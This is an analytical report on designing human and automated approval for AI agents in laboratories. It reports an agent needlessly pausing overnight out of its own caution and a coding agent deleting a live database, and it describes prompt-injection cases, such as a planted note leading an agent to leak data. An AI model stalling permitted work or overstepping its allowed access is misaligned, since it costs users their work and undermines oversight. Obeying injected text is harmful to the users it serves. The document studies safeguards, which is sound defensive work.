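Two approvers' errors can be dependent even if they never meet, because some hazards are harder to recognise than others. In an earlier version of this example, three of the four hazards were technical mistakes that an approver caught 93 per cent of the time, and nobody could recognise the fourth. The average catch rate was still 70 per cent. A second approver with the same abilities would catch nearly all the technical mistakes the first one missed, but would also approve the fourth hazard. Together they would miss about 25 per cent of hazards, compared with 9 per cent if their errors were independent. That is worse than what THERP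 calls high dependence. Choosing a second approver from a different field might help, but putting the two in separate rooms wouldn't.

A second approver adds much less when both are poor at the job. The paid testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands. Two independent approvers at that level would still miss about 75 per cent, or about 80 per cent at high dependence. It would take nine independent approvers at that level to match one who catches 70 per cent. A laboratory with weak approvers will therefore gain more by improving the first than by adding a second.

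The THERP handbook gave no documented basis for the weights in its formulas and recommended revising them when data became available, as Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Engineers have used the original weights for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weight from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. They counted how often a student who had failed at one action also failed at a later one, and calculated how far this exceeded the failure rate expected without dependence. Their eight printed examples range from about 20 to 100 per cent. THERP uses 5, 14 and 50 per cent for its three middle levels of dependence. But in each example, only one or two of the 12 to 16 students failed at both actions. The researchers also couldn't measure the failure rate without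 dependence directly, so they took it from another method.

The percentages also come from successive actions by one person, not checks by two people, so they don't carry over to approvers. Dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the display or were different types of task. If that holds between people, two approvers who look at different evidence should fail together less often than two who look at the same evidence.

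In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer model that accounts for how the first failure changes the situation for the next person to act. In a laboratory, the most obvious change is that the first approver's signature is now on the form.

### How people check in pairs

The experiment closest to having two people monitor an automated system found no benefit from the second person. In the flight simulation with 144 students described earlier, Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. Pairs and individuals missed about the same number of events that the computer aid failed to announce, and followed about the same number of its wrong instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal article on the experiment, reports the same result.

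Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 per cent. If two people with that miss rate watched independently, they would both miss an average of about 0.6 of the six.

The second student's job differed from an approver's, however. The "pilot" flew and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" shared responsibility for watching the instruments and also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. This arrangement resembles a laboratory where the second approver is a scientist busy with something else. The experiment does not show how well a partner with no other work would have done.

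People may also try less hard in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen to spot brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Hospitals have far more experience with double checks, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, each nurse examines the medicine and the order separately. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by reading out the drug's name.

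A trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, compared the two methods with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In 41 two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses used both methods while giving medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. Nurses detected 66.3 per cent of the errors with single checks and 77.7 per cent with independent double checks.

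The share of errors missed fell from 33.7 to 22.3 per cent. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, it would have fallen to about 11 per cent. Putting these averages into THERP's formula gives a weight of 49 per cent, almost exactly its "high" level. The match may be luck, since it rests on one trial and an undocumented number, but the trial shows that separate checks can miss the same errors far more often than they would by chance.

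The whole benefit came from experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2 to 82.5 per cent with double checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 73.0 per cent with single checks and 67.0 per cent with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. The detection rate of these less experienced nurses was 26 per cent higher when they checked alone than when they went first and knew somebody would check after them, which is evidence of loafing. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

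Earlier trials are harder to interpret. A 2012 review by Alsulami and colleagues found only three quantitative studies of double-checking. By 2019, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues had 13 for their own review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, but rated only three as good. Three of the 13 were randomised trials:

- On three wards for older patients, double-checking went with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, against 2.98 for single-checking. The researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors.
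- In a trial of insulin injections, the benefit was no longer statistically reliable once the analysis allowed for repeated injections by the same nurse. The double-checking group also reported its own errors, while researchers looked for the other group's errors in medical records.
- In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33 per cent of the double-checking group caught a wrong dose, against 9 per cent of the single-checking group. All of the double-checking group caught a wrong drug, against 54 per cent.

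The simulation by Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) is the best of the three, but its two groups gave different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin whether or not a double check is required. Two thirds of the double-checking group still missed the wrong dose. The researchers also saw junior nurses defer to senior ones, according to the review.

Hospital practice is much further from the ideal. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had trained observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required independent double checks for 3,563 of these doses, and its policy explained the procedure step by step. Nurses independently checked 36 of them, or 1 per cent. Another 92.5 per cent received a primed check, in which one nurse gives the other information that could influence the result.

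Among the doses that required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did the check and 71 when they did not. The observers saw too few independent checks to judge whether those worked. The comparison group had only 231 doses, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit from primed checks. The checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

When double-checking was optional, nurses chose it for about a quarter of the doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest. These nurses may have been unusually careful, or less busy, since they were less likely to be doing two things at once. People may also check more closely when they have asked for the check themselves. Counting signatures would not reveal any of these differences, in a laboratory or a hospital. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a completed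 form does not prove that anyone checked independently.

*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* is a reply to Koyama and colleagues by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which recommends double checks for selected medicines. The institute agrees that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should keep using double checks judiciously. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a simulation that supports this view. Nurses detected 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors when the second nurse's checklist had no prompt to verify the patient's identity, and 80 per cent when it did.

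Good evidence also supports getting a second opinion on a difficult judgement. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* describes a randomised trial with 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, where one physician often manages a patient alone. When physicians systematically checked each other's cases, adverse events fell by 40 per cent. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018) add in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* that most of the reduction was in near misses, so the effect on harm is less certain. Deciding whether an experiment is wise is probably more like reviewing a patient's case than reading the label on a syringe.

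### Could a second approver make things worse?

Scott Sagan's argument about redundancy goes further than the nursing trials. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that more guards could leave nuclear sites less secure, for three reasons:

- *Common-mode error.* An addition meant as a backup can introduce a new way for the whole system to fail. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* gives Sagan's example of extra aircraft engines, any of which could explode and bring the plane down. Similarly, every extra guard might be an infiltrator.
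- *Social shirking.* People do less because they expect others to do the work.
- *Overcompensation.* People take bigger risks because they feel better protected. A scientist might let an agent attempt a more dangerous synthesis because two colleagues have to approve it.

An infiltrator is less of a threat as an approver than as a guard, provided both approvers must agree. A malicious second approver can block good experiments but can't authorize a bad one alone. They could still do harm if the job gave them other powers, such as access to the freezer or to the software's settings.

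Shirking applies directly to two-person approval, because each approver may rely on the other to check. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who each had to confirm the identity of some helicopters. The second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. Laboratory approvers could just as easily mistake a signature that means "I have seen this request" for one that means "I have checked it".

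Sagan illustrated shirking with a numerical model, and Bunn's reply shows how much the result depends on the model's assumptions. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard would reduce everyone's effectiveness to 85 per cent of its previous level. The table combines the guards' individual chances of success, assuming their failures are otherwise independent.

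| Guards | Total effectiveness, Sagan's model | Total effectiveness, Bunn's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The models disagree completely about six guards but barely differ about two. Even under Sagan's assumptions, a second guard helps, though a third does not. If one approver working alone catches 70 per cent of hazards, a pair would do no better only if shirking cut each approver's catch rate to about 45 per cent or lower. That is a large fall, but the 2026 trial's results for early-career nurses show that a second checker may bring no measurable benefit.

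Bunn also describes how reinforcements can make each guard more effective, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. Similarly, an approver may find it easier to refuse a professor's request when a colleague also has to agree to it. Bunn noted that nobody had published data on the strength of any of these effects at nuclear sites, and suggested measuring them in mock attacks.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three hypotheses in a computer simulation. The results supported the hypotheses about common-mode error and shirking but not the one about overcompensation. This does not settle the disagreement, because the results follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how strong these effects are among real guards.

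### A person and an automated checker

The second approver could also be software, either an interlock with fixed rules or an AI model that judges each request. Software doesn't get tired, and a professor can't intimidate it. Nobody appears to have directly compared pairs of human approvers with pairs made up of a person and an automated checker in a laboratory, but Anthropic's coding study allows a rough comparison for software commands.

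The tester and the classifier both missed the command in 110 of the 1,053 cases. One tester paired with the classifier would therefore have missed about 10 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for two independent testers.

Almost all of this protection comes from the classifier, which would have missed 11 per cent on its own. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those that it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

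A more accurate second approver would add more. If the approver in the laboratory example misses 30 per cent of hazards and an independent checker misses 11 per cent, together they miss 3.3 per cent. The classifier for software commands blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in ordinary use. If the laboratory checker blocked safe requests at the same rate, the pair would wrongly refuse about 48 a year, compared with 79 for two people. Nobody knows whether a checker for laboratory actions would be as accurate as one for software commands.

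The testers made their decisions without relying on the classifier. People who know that a machine is also checking may look less closely, as Skitka's first flight experiment showed. The computer aid in that experiment failed to announce six events. People working without an aid missed 3 per cent of these, so a person who checked just as carefully alongside the aid would have missed about 0.2 events on average. People working with the aid missed 2.4, which means that about two fifths of the benefit of adding a person was lost.

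Shared blind spots would undo the gain even if the person stayed alert. Suppose that one hazard in ten involves a false entry in the laboratory's database, and that the approver and the checker both rely on that database. Their individual miss rates are still 30 and 11 per cent, but together they miss just over 10 per cent of hazards instead of 3.3. Even if they caught every other hazard, they would still miss the 10 per cent that neither can detect.

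A false database entry would also fool two people if neither looked at the tube. Other blind spots are specific to software. If the checker uses the same AI model as the agent, it may make the same error in converting units or follow the same false instruction in a downloaded document. A human approver might miss a hazard one day and catch it the next, but a fixed rule misses it every time, so a malicious user who discovers the gap can keep using it.

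How well a software check protects against an insider depends on who controls it. An interlock can't be bribed, but the person who maintains it may be able to switch it off. If that person is also the human approver, they can disable the interlock and then sign the request themselves, so the laboratory has only one approver. Adding a second human approver, or having the interlock maintained by an administrator who cannot approve requests, would mean that two people had to collude.

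## How should sign-off be designed?

A laboratory must first decide which requests go to approvers and automated checkers, because they can stop only the requests that reach them. It must then decide how much each approval covers, what approvers see, what happens when nobody answers, and what prevents the agent from acting while it waits.

### Which actions reach a person?

People miss more hazards when hazards are rare and requests repeat, so routine requests should not go to approvers. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software in which AI agents run scientific computing jobs. An agent may read files and edit those in the user's own folders without asking, but it needs approval to write anywhere else or to submit a job. A laboratory could similarly let an agent read sensors and use replaceable material freely, require one approver for irreversible steps, and require two for irreversible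 steps that could also do severe harm.

The developers of PegasusAI Studio want evidence that an agent performs a class of actions reliably before they stop requiring approval for it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, defines six levels of autonomy and typically requires hundreds of operations without an incident before a system moves from constant human monitoring to independent work within strict limits. After an incident, the system automatically drops back to a lower level.

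After an agent completes n operations without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A clean record of 300 operations is therefore consistent with one incident in every hundred. That rate may be acceptable for pipetting a buffer, but not for moving a pathogen, so actions with severe consequences should stay with people however good the agent's record is.

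Automatic rules also let hazards through. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates written laboratory rules into checks that run during an experiment. The checks reduced the rate of unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent, so about three in five remained. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites another system in which a language model wrote the rules and missed nearly 30 per cent of the necessary ones. Experts should test such rules before a laboratory uses them in place of human approval.

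### Approving a campaign, a script or an action

Approving each action separately uses the latest information but produces the most requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. The company's coding product therefore offers a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before anything happens. Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgement over the plan as a whole, but it doesn't report whether they catch dangerous plans more often this way.

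The limits in a campaign approval also affect how the agent behaves. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* tested the agent with different injection limits in replays of the Toronto campaign. With four injections, the agent identified the best treatment in two of three replays. With eight or more, it did so in every replay, and with 12 or more it also ranked all six treatments. A chemist who wanted only the best treatment could therefore have approved eight injections instead of 28. The team ran at most three replays per limit on a single plate, so eight isn't a general figure, but a laboratory can use the same method to set its own limits.

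A laboratory can approve a script for repeated work. QuEra had Claude develop a program that restores a laser's frequency after a disturbance, and the finished program runs without Claude. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), it succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. People can read and test such a program before they approve it, and its instructions will not change during an unattended run. The drawback is that any change to the script needs new testing and approval.

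Most laboratories will need to combine approval for whole campaigns with approval for individual steps. One approval can cover a campaign's recoverable steps, but two people should approve each severe and irreversible step at the last point when it can still be stopped.

### What should the approver see?

Hossain and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in November 2026. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right. The request is unsafe only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

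The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
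| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The fourth display showed the user's restriction word for word. The one statement above the buttons was that the file came from the full invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. This wasn't labeled a violation. The reviewer could open the events that supported the statement.

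Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first display and the third, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers rearranged the same facts. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction from rearranging was 7.9 points, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so rearranging may have had no effect.

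People also refused more legitimate requests. They were readier to refuse with the fourth display than with the first, but they were also better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. In signal detection terms, the criterion fell from 0.75 to 0.19, and sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8.

The consequence display did not help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with it and 7 of 30 with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how material passed through several files or tubes. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain itself.

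Suppose a laboratory's rules leave 200 of its 2,000 yearly requests for an approver to review, and 4 of those are hazardous. At the rates in the table, an approver with the fourth display would stop 3.0 hazards instead of 1.8, and wrongly refuse 28 safe requests instead of 16. The extra reading would take less than an hour a year. Real approvers would probably do worse, because only one request in 50 would be hazardous, and because the volunteers didn't know the work or the people waiting for an answer.

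The approver now also has to trust the display, which can be wrong. In a separate test, the software behind it correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations. When its records were incomplete, its detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86 to 64 per cent. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong. A laboratory's display should therefore show when evidence is missing, and take the details of the action from the instruments' records instead of the agent's description.

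### Keeping two approvers independent

A second approver adds little if both approvers tend to miss the same hazards. The simplest remedy is to ask each one a different question that must be answered from different evidence. One might judge the biology from test results while the other visually inspects the container. The software should hide the first answer until it has recorded the second. Neither approver should work for the other or for the user whose experiment is waiting.

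When two approvers answer different questions, neither question may cover a particular hazard. Both approvers should therefore see the user's goal and the combined consequence, and either should be able to refuse for a reason outside their own question. If they disagree, the action should not go ahead. They can discuss it afterwards, but if one of them changes their answer, the record should keep the original answer, the new one and the reason for the change.

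### What does silence mean?

If an action is severe and irreversible, the agent should treat no answer as a refusal. Each request needs a deadline, after which it lapses and the agent puts the material into a stable state, such as frozen in a closed tube. If the material has no stable state, the laboratory should get approval before the run starts or have an approver on call.

This rule delays work when it covers too much, as at QuEra, where the agent waited overnight for confirmation of minor laser adjustments. According to noze, the agent ran 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours in one part of the pilot, or about 23 an hour. At that rate, a ten-hour overnight pause would mean about 227 fewer experiments.

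Waiting for approval is worthwhile when the chance that the approver prevents a loss, multiplied by the size of that loss, exceeds the loss caused by the delay. According to QuEra, software detected and reversed every setting that made the laser lose its frequency during tuning, and an expert needs five to ten minutes to restore the frequency by hand. A ten-hour wait isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to save those ten minutes. Possible damage to the equipment could justify a wait, because the agent was controlling about $700,000 worth of it, but hardware interlocks guarded against such damage.

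These pauses came from the agent's own caution and no rule required them, so the laboratory had no reason to have anyone on call. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A laboratory can avoid many such pauses by listing in advance which adjustments never need confirmation.

### How should limits change?

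The Toronto researcher bypassed the approval procedure because the software had no way to amend an approved campaign. Approvals can also be too easy to amend. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 16 let users limit what the agent may access. But each click on "always allow" widens those limits, and no product had a principled way to narrow them again. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, which Wang and colleagues attribute to limits that were too broad for the task.

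Loosening a limit should require the same approvers as the original limit, which should apply until those approvers agree to the change. Anyone should be able to tighten a limit immediately. A looser limit should expire when the task that needed it ends. Approvers should see the original limit beside the proposed one, because ten small increases can add up to a total increase that nobody would have approved.

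How long an amendment takes depends mainly on who has to approve it. The Toronto researcher was both the user and the approver, so an amendment would have taken one more click. With two independent approvers, it might take until the next morning, which gives people a reason to set generous limits at the start. A laboratory can weaken that incentive by arranging for amendments to be decided quickly during working hours.

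### Where should the block be?

The strength of an approval requirement depends on the mechanism that blocks the action. In Toronto, software on the laboratory server stopped nine of the 12 refused requests, and software on the instrument's computer stopped the other three. The server checked the campaign's limits, while the instrument's computer checked such things as the approved methods and the queue. The agent could not reach the instrument directly. But if the server's check had failed, the instrument's computer would probably have accepted an injection beyond the approved number, as long as it used an approved method.

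The final check is safer in the instrument or a physical lock. QuEra says the Model Hardware Standard enforces device limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the AI model. In another quantum laboratory, an agent writes its own control code for trapped-ion experiments. QLab and Duke University have specified, for each operation, what needs human authorisation and what the agent may decide.

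The mechanism must also allow only the exact action the approvers saw. Hossain and colleagues built a gate that ties each approval to the exact details of the action and blocks anything their monitor flags or cannot judge. They tested it on two small AI models attacked with malicious content. The gate reduced the number of runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. With the gate, each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

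An approval to move a tube could specify the tube's barcode, its destination and the version of the procedure, and be valid only once. If someone relabeled the tube, the approvers would have to review the move again.

### What published designs leave to people

Most published laboratory designs automate the checks on individual actions and leave people with the plan, the limits or the exceptions.

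| Design | What software checks | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-SDL | Physical limits, before and during each action | May review new or high-risk experiments |
| Osprey, as *Safe-SDL* describes it | Not detailed there | Approve each plan before the agent uses hardware |
| Toronto campaign | Approved limits, methods and availability | Approve the limits, switch the agent on and stop it if necessary |
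| Toronto campaign with El Agente Seguro (proposed) | The same, plus chemical hazards | Approve the limits after seeing a hazard assessment |
| VERID | Volumes, clearances, speeds and chemical compatibility, in simulation | Inspect odd results and record corrections |

Safe-SDL relies the least on people. The agent submits a request, and the software reserves the equipment, simulates the action, checks the simulation against the limits, carries out the action and confirms the result, without requiring human approval. While the action runs, a control barrier function can correct the agent's command. This rule tightens as the equipment approaches a limit.

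Suppose a reaction must stay below 80 degrees. Software can limit the heating rate to 0.1 × (80 − T) degrees a minute, where T is the current temperature. At 60 degrees, the heater may add 2 degrees a minute, and at 78 degrees only 0.2. If the agent requests 5 degrees a minute at 60, the software limits it to 2. A person could not do this reliably for hours. But this kind of rule works only for quantities that a sensor can measure and a model can predict, and it would not stop the agent from heating the wrong organism.

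*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that uses limits like those in Safe-SDL but relies on people to interpret ambiguous results. Their corrections go into the records the system learns from. This makes good use of their expertise, but inspecting an odd result comes too late if the step that produced it was irreversible.

El Agente Seguro, the chemical-safety agent that the Toronto team proposes to add, would assess hazards before a person approves the campaign. That is the right time, because the person can still change the plan. But the team hasn't tested the combination, and the approver might come to trust the assessment too much. To guard against that, the approver could write down the main hazard before reading the assessment.

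### Testing approvers with planted hazards

None of these choices shows whether a particular approver catches hazards. Airports measure this for luggage screeners with the projected weapons described earlier. The software records whether the screener reports each one, then reveals that it was fake. Because the testers know each target is there, they can calculate the screener's detection rate during ordinary work.

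But it tests only how well people read pictures. News reports in 2015 revealed that undercover investigators had taken fake weapons or explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, so they don't show how many of the failures came from misreading X-rays. A laboratory needs both kinds of test. A planted request with a wrong volume tests whether the approver reads it, and a wrongly labelled tube of coloured water tests whether anyone looks at the tube. The software must be unable to carry out a planted request, even if every approver signs it.

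The number of planted hazards depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a detection rate p and a margin of error e, at 95 per cent confidence, the laboratory needs about n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e². If p is about 70 per cent:

| Margin of error | Planted hazards needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points either way | 21 |
| 15 points | 36 |
| 10 points | 81 |
| 5 points | 323 |

An approver who spent five minutes on each of 81 planted requests would need just under seven hours. If both approvers judged the same 81 requests separately, the laboratory could also estimate how strongly their errors depend on each other. When each approver misses 30 per cent of the requests, about 7 requests should be missed by both if their errors are independent, and about 16 if their errors are highly dependent.

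If a laboratory prefers a pass mark, requiring approvers to catch 29 out of 29 planted hazards is too harsh a test for deciding who may be an approver. A perfect score shows, at 95 per cent confidence, a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, but someone whose true detection rate is 95 per cent would pass less than a quarter of the time.

Planting hazards also raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If 81 planted hazards join the 200 real requests, about 30 per cent of what the approver sees is hazardous. This helps approvers catch real hazards while the planting continues, but the measured rate would be too optimistic if it stopped. The planted hazards also need to vary, since practice with one kind may not help with another. The laboratory should tell approvers that it plants hazards but not when, and should not punish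 anyone for a single miss.

### One request from start to finish

In an invented case that uses these choices, an agent in a university containment suite is studying a modified bacterium that can infect people. Under the campaign's limits, it may grow the bacterium, heat samples to kill it and test them for survivors. Nothing may leave the suite without two approvals. On Wednesday morning, the agent asks to send a heated sample to an ordinary room next door, where a mass spectrometer can identify its proteins.

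| Entry | Approval record, Wednesday 10:00 |
|---|---|
| User's instruction, word for word | "Identify the protein. Nothing living leaves the suite." |
| Exact action | Move tube 207, containing 0.8 ml, through the hatch to the mass spectrometer |
| Combined consequence | Material from a live culture would leave containment after one heat treatment |
| Missing evidence | The test for survivors has no result until Friday |
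| Last point of recall | Before the outer door of the hatch opens |
| If either approver has not answered by 16:00 | The request lapses, and the agent puts the tube in the suite's freezer |
| Question for the biosafety officer | What shows, apart from the agent's account, that nothing in the tube can grow? |
| Question for the technician | Is this the right tube, is it sealed and clean outside, and who will receive it? |

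The technician reads the label, checks the seal, phones the spectrometer room and answers yes at 10:20. The biosafety officer, who can't see that answer, opens the heater's own log, which shows the right temperature for the right time. But the agent spread 0.2 ml of the original 1 ml on a nutrient plate only that morning, and any surviving bacteria will need up to 48 hours to form visible colonies. She refuses at 10:35, writing that heating does not prove the bacteria are dead, and the hatch stays locked.

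At 10:50 the agent asks to send tube 208 instead. The software refuses automatically, because tube 208 came from the same culture and the officer's reason applies to both.

The officer also thinks the test is too small. If five bacteria had survived in the original 1 ml and each could grow into a colony, the chance that a 0.2 ml test would miss them all would be 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Testing half of the sample would reduce this to 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent. The campaign's limits don't allow the agent to use that much, so it proposes an amendment.

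| Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount used to test for survivors | 0.2 ml per tube | 0.5 ml for tube 207, until Friday at 17:00; 0.2 ml for others |
| Evidence needed before a request to leave the suite | None stated | No growth after 48 hours, for every tube |
| Most that may leave, with two approvals | 0.8 ml per tube | 0.5 ml per tube |

The first change loosens a limit and expires, while the other two tighten the rules and stay in force. Both approvers sign version 2 at 11:40, and at noon the agent spreads another 0.3 ml on a second plate.

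On Friday at noon, neither plate shows any growth. The agent submits a new request for the remaining 0.5 ml. The technician's earlier approval doesn't carry over, because the amount has changed and the tube has been open since. The officer looks at the plates herself, the technician checks the tube again, and both approve. The agent doesn't control the hatch lock, which reads the tube's barcode and opens once.

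Because of the refusal, the user lost two days and 0.3 ml of sample and had to rebook the spectrometer. The refusal also kept the people next door, who work without protective equipment, from opening a tube before anyone had finished testing it.

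## Should sign-off be required?

The university in that example chose its own rules. No rule written for AI agents prohibits another laboratory from letting its agent open the hatch without asking anyone. A sign-off requirement from a legislature, a funder, an insurer or a cloud laboratory's operator would remove that choice.

The argument for a requirement has four premises:

1. Some laboratory actions are irreversible and could do severe harm.
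2. An AI agent can propose such an action by mistake, or because someone told it to.
3. A person who examines the proposal can sometimes tell that it is wrong.
4. The harm that this prevents is worth more than the time and research that approval costs.

If all four conditions hold for a type of action, laboratories should use sign-off for it. Requiring them to do so is justified only where they may not do it voluntarily. They may not because a laboratory bears the whole delay of waiting for an approver, while its neighbours bear much of the harm if an organism escapes. When the laboratory can lose only its own plate of reagents, it already has every reason to choose sensibly, and a rule would add nothing.

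### Why single out agents?

Few people would dispute that releasing a dangerous culture is irreversible and severe. It is harder to explain why a release by an AI agent needs a rule if a release by a technician does not.

Le Cong, a Stanford associate professor and co-founder of LabOS, told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that AI was unlikely to escape its limits and cause physical harm. To make and release a virus, for example, it would still need a human accomplice. He added that researchers are making progress in connecting AI to laboratories. But each connection can remove one of the people his argument relies on. A technician told to pour a live culture down the drain may refuse, if only for their own safety. Requiring human sign-off would restore that check at the few steps where it matters most.

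Cong also compares laboratory AI to self-driving cars, which he says crash 68 per cent less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment. Agents may likewise make fewer mistakes than technicians. But nobody has comparable accident figures for laboratory agents, and their mistakes may be less independent than those of technicians, because every laboratory that uses a model shares its blind spots. Even a rare mistake justifies a check if it could do enough harm.

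The comparison suggests that the rule should depend on the action rather than on who proposes it. If shipping a pathogen needs two approvers when an agent proposes it, it should probably also need two when a tired postdoctoral researcher does.

### How often should the agent ask?

Tang, Jin and colleagues make the strictest proposal in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024), published in *Nature Communications* the next year as *Risks of AI scientists*. They argue that researchers must put risk control ahead of autonomous capability. In the 2024 version, users would need training and a licence, which they could lose for irresponsible use. A committee would review each project before it started, as ethics boards do for clinical studies. They also suggest that a committee of human experts could approve every use of a critical software tool.

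That last measure could work only if the list of critical tools were very short. The Toronto agent made 465 tool calls in one small campaign, too many for any committee to consider. A list of tools is also a poor guide to danger, because the same tool can move a harmless buffer or a pathogen. Tang and colleagues recognise that one action can have very different consequences in different contexts.

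Cong recommends telling the agent, "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Nobody then has to predict every dangerous action, because anything unforeseen goes to a person by default. But the protocol itself may contain a dangerous step, such as heating a culture too briefly to kill it. The instruction also relies on the agent to notice when it is departing from the protocol. An interlock that compares each command with the protocol would enforce the same default more reliably.

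The Toronto researchers ask even less of the approver. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* argues that laboratories should achieve autonomy by defining where an agent may act, with a person approving the limits once and returning only for exceptional decisions. The campaign gives some evidence that the software can hold an agent to approved limits. But the researchers haven't yet tested a run in which an undesirable condition pauses the experiment for human review, so there is no evidence from the campaign that the system would summon a person in time.

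*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls for physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review. Stopping for review suits problems that develop gradually, such as a culture growing faster than expected, but not steps that finish in a second.

These proposals are compatible. Cong, Tang and colleagues and the Toronto team would all let an agent do routine work without asking each time, so the practical dispute is over how many kinds of action should require sign-off.

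### Does a signature give false assurance?

The weakest of the four premises is that a person can detect a bad request. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands, while people who had the best display in Hossain's experiment refused about three quarters of unsafe requests. Both groups detected some bad requests, but these rates have very different implications for a sign-off rule.

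Ben Green, who studies public-sector algorithms at the University of Michigan, makes the most developed case against relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence he reviewed suggests that people generally can't. He concludes that such policies fail to help and also do harm, because they give officials a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because someone will check its output, and when the output injures someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to check. In February 2025, he added that checking is also poor because overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

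Sign-off can make a laboratory less safe if it gives scientists false assurance. Suppose approvers catch a share d of hazardous requests, but scientists check their plans less carefully because sign-off exists, which multiplies the number of hazardous requests by k. The number that get through is then k(1 − d) times what it was without sign-off, so the laboratory is safer only if k is less than 1/(1 − d).

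| Share of hazards that approvers catch | Increase in hazardous requests that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 16% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 233% |
| 90% | 900% |

If approvers are good, sign-off would do net harm only if scientists became extremely careless. If approvers are as poor as Anthropic's testers, scientists would only have to become slightly less careful. Nobody has measured k in a laboratory, but the risk of false assurance depends on how well approvers perform, which a laboratory can test.

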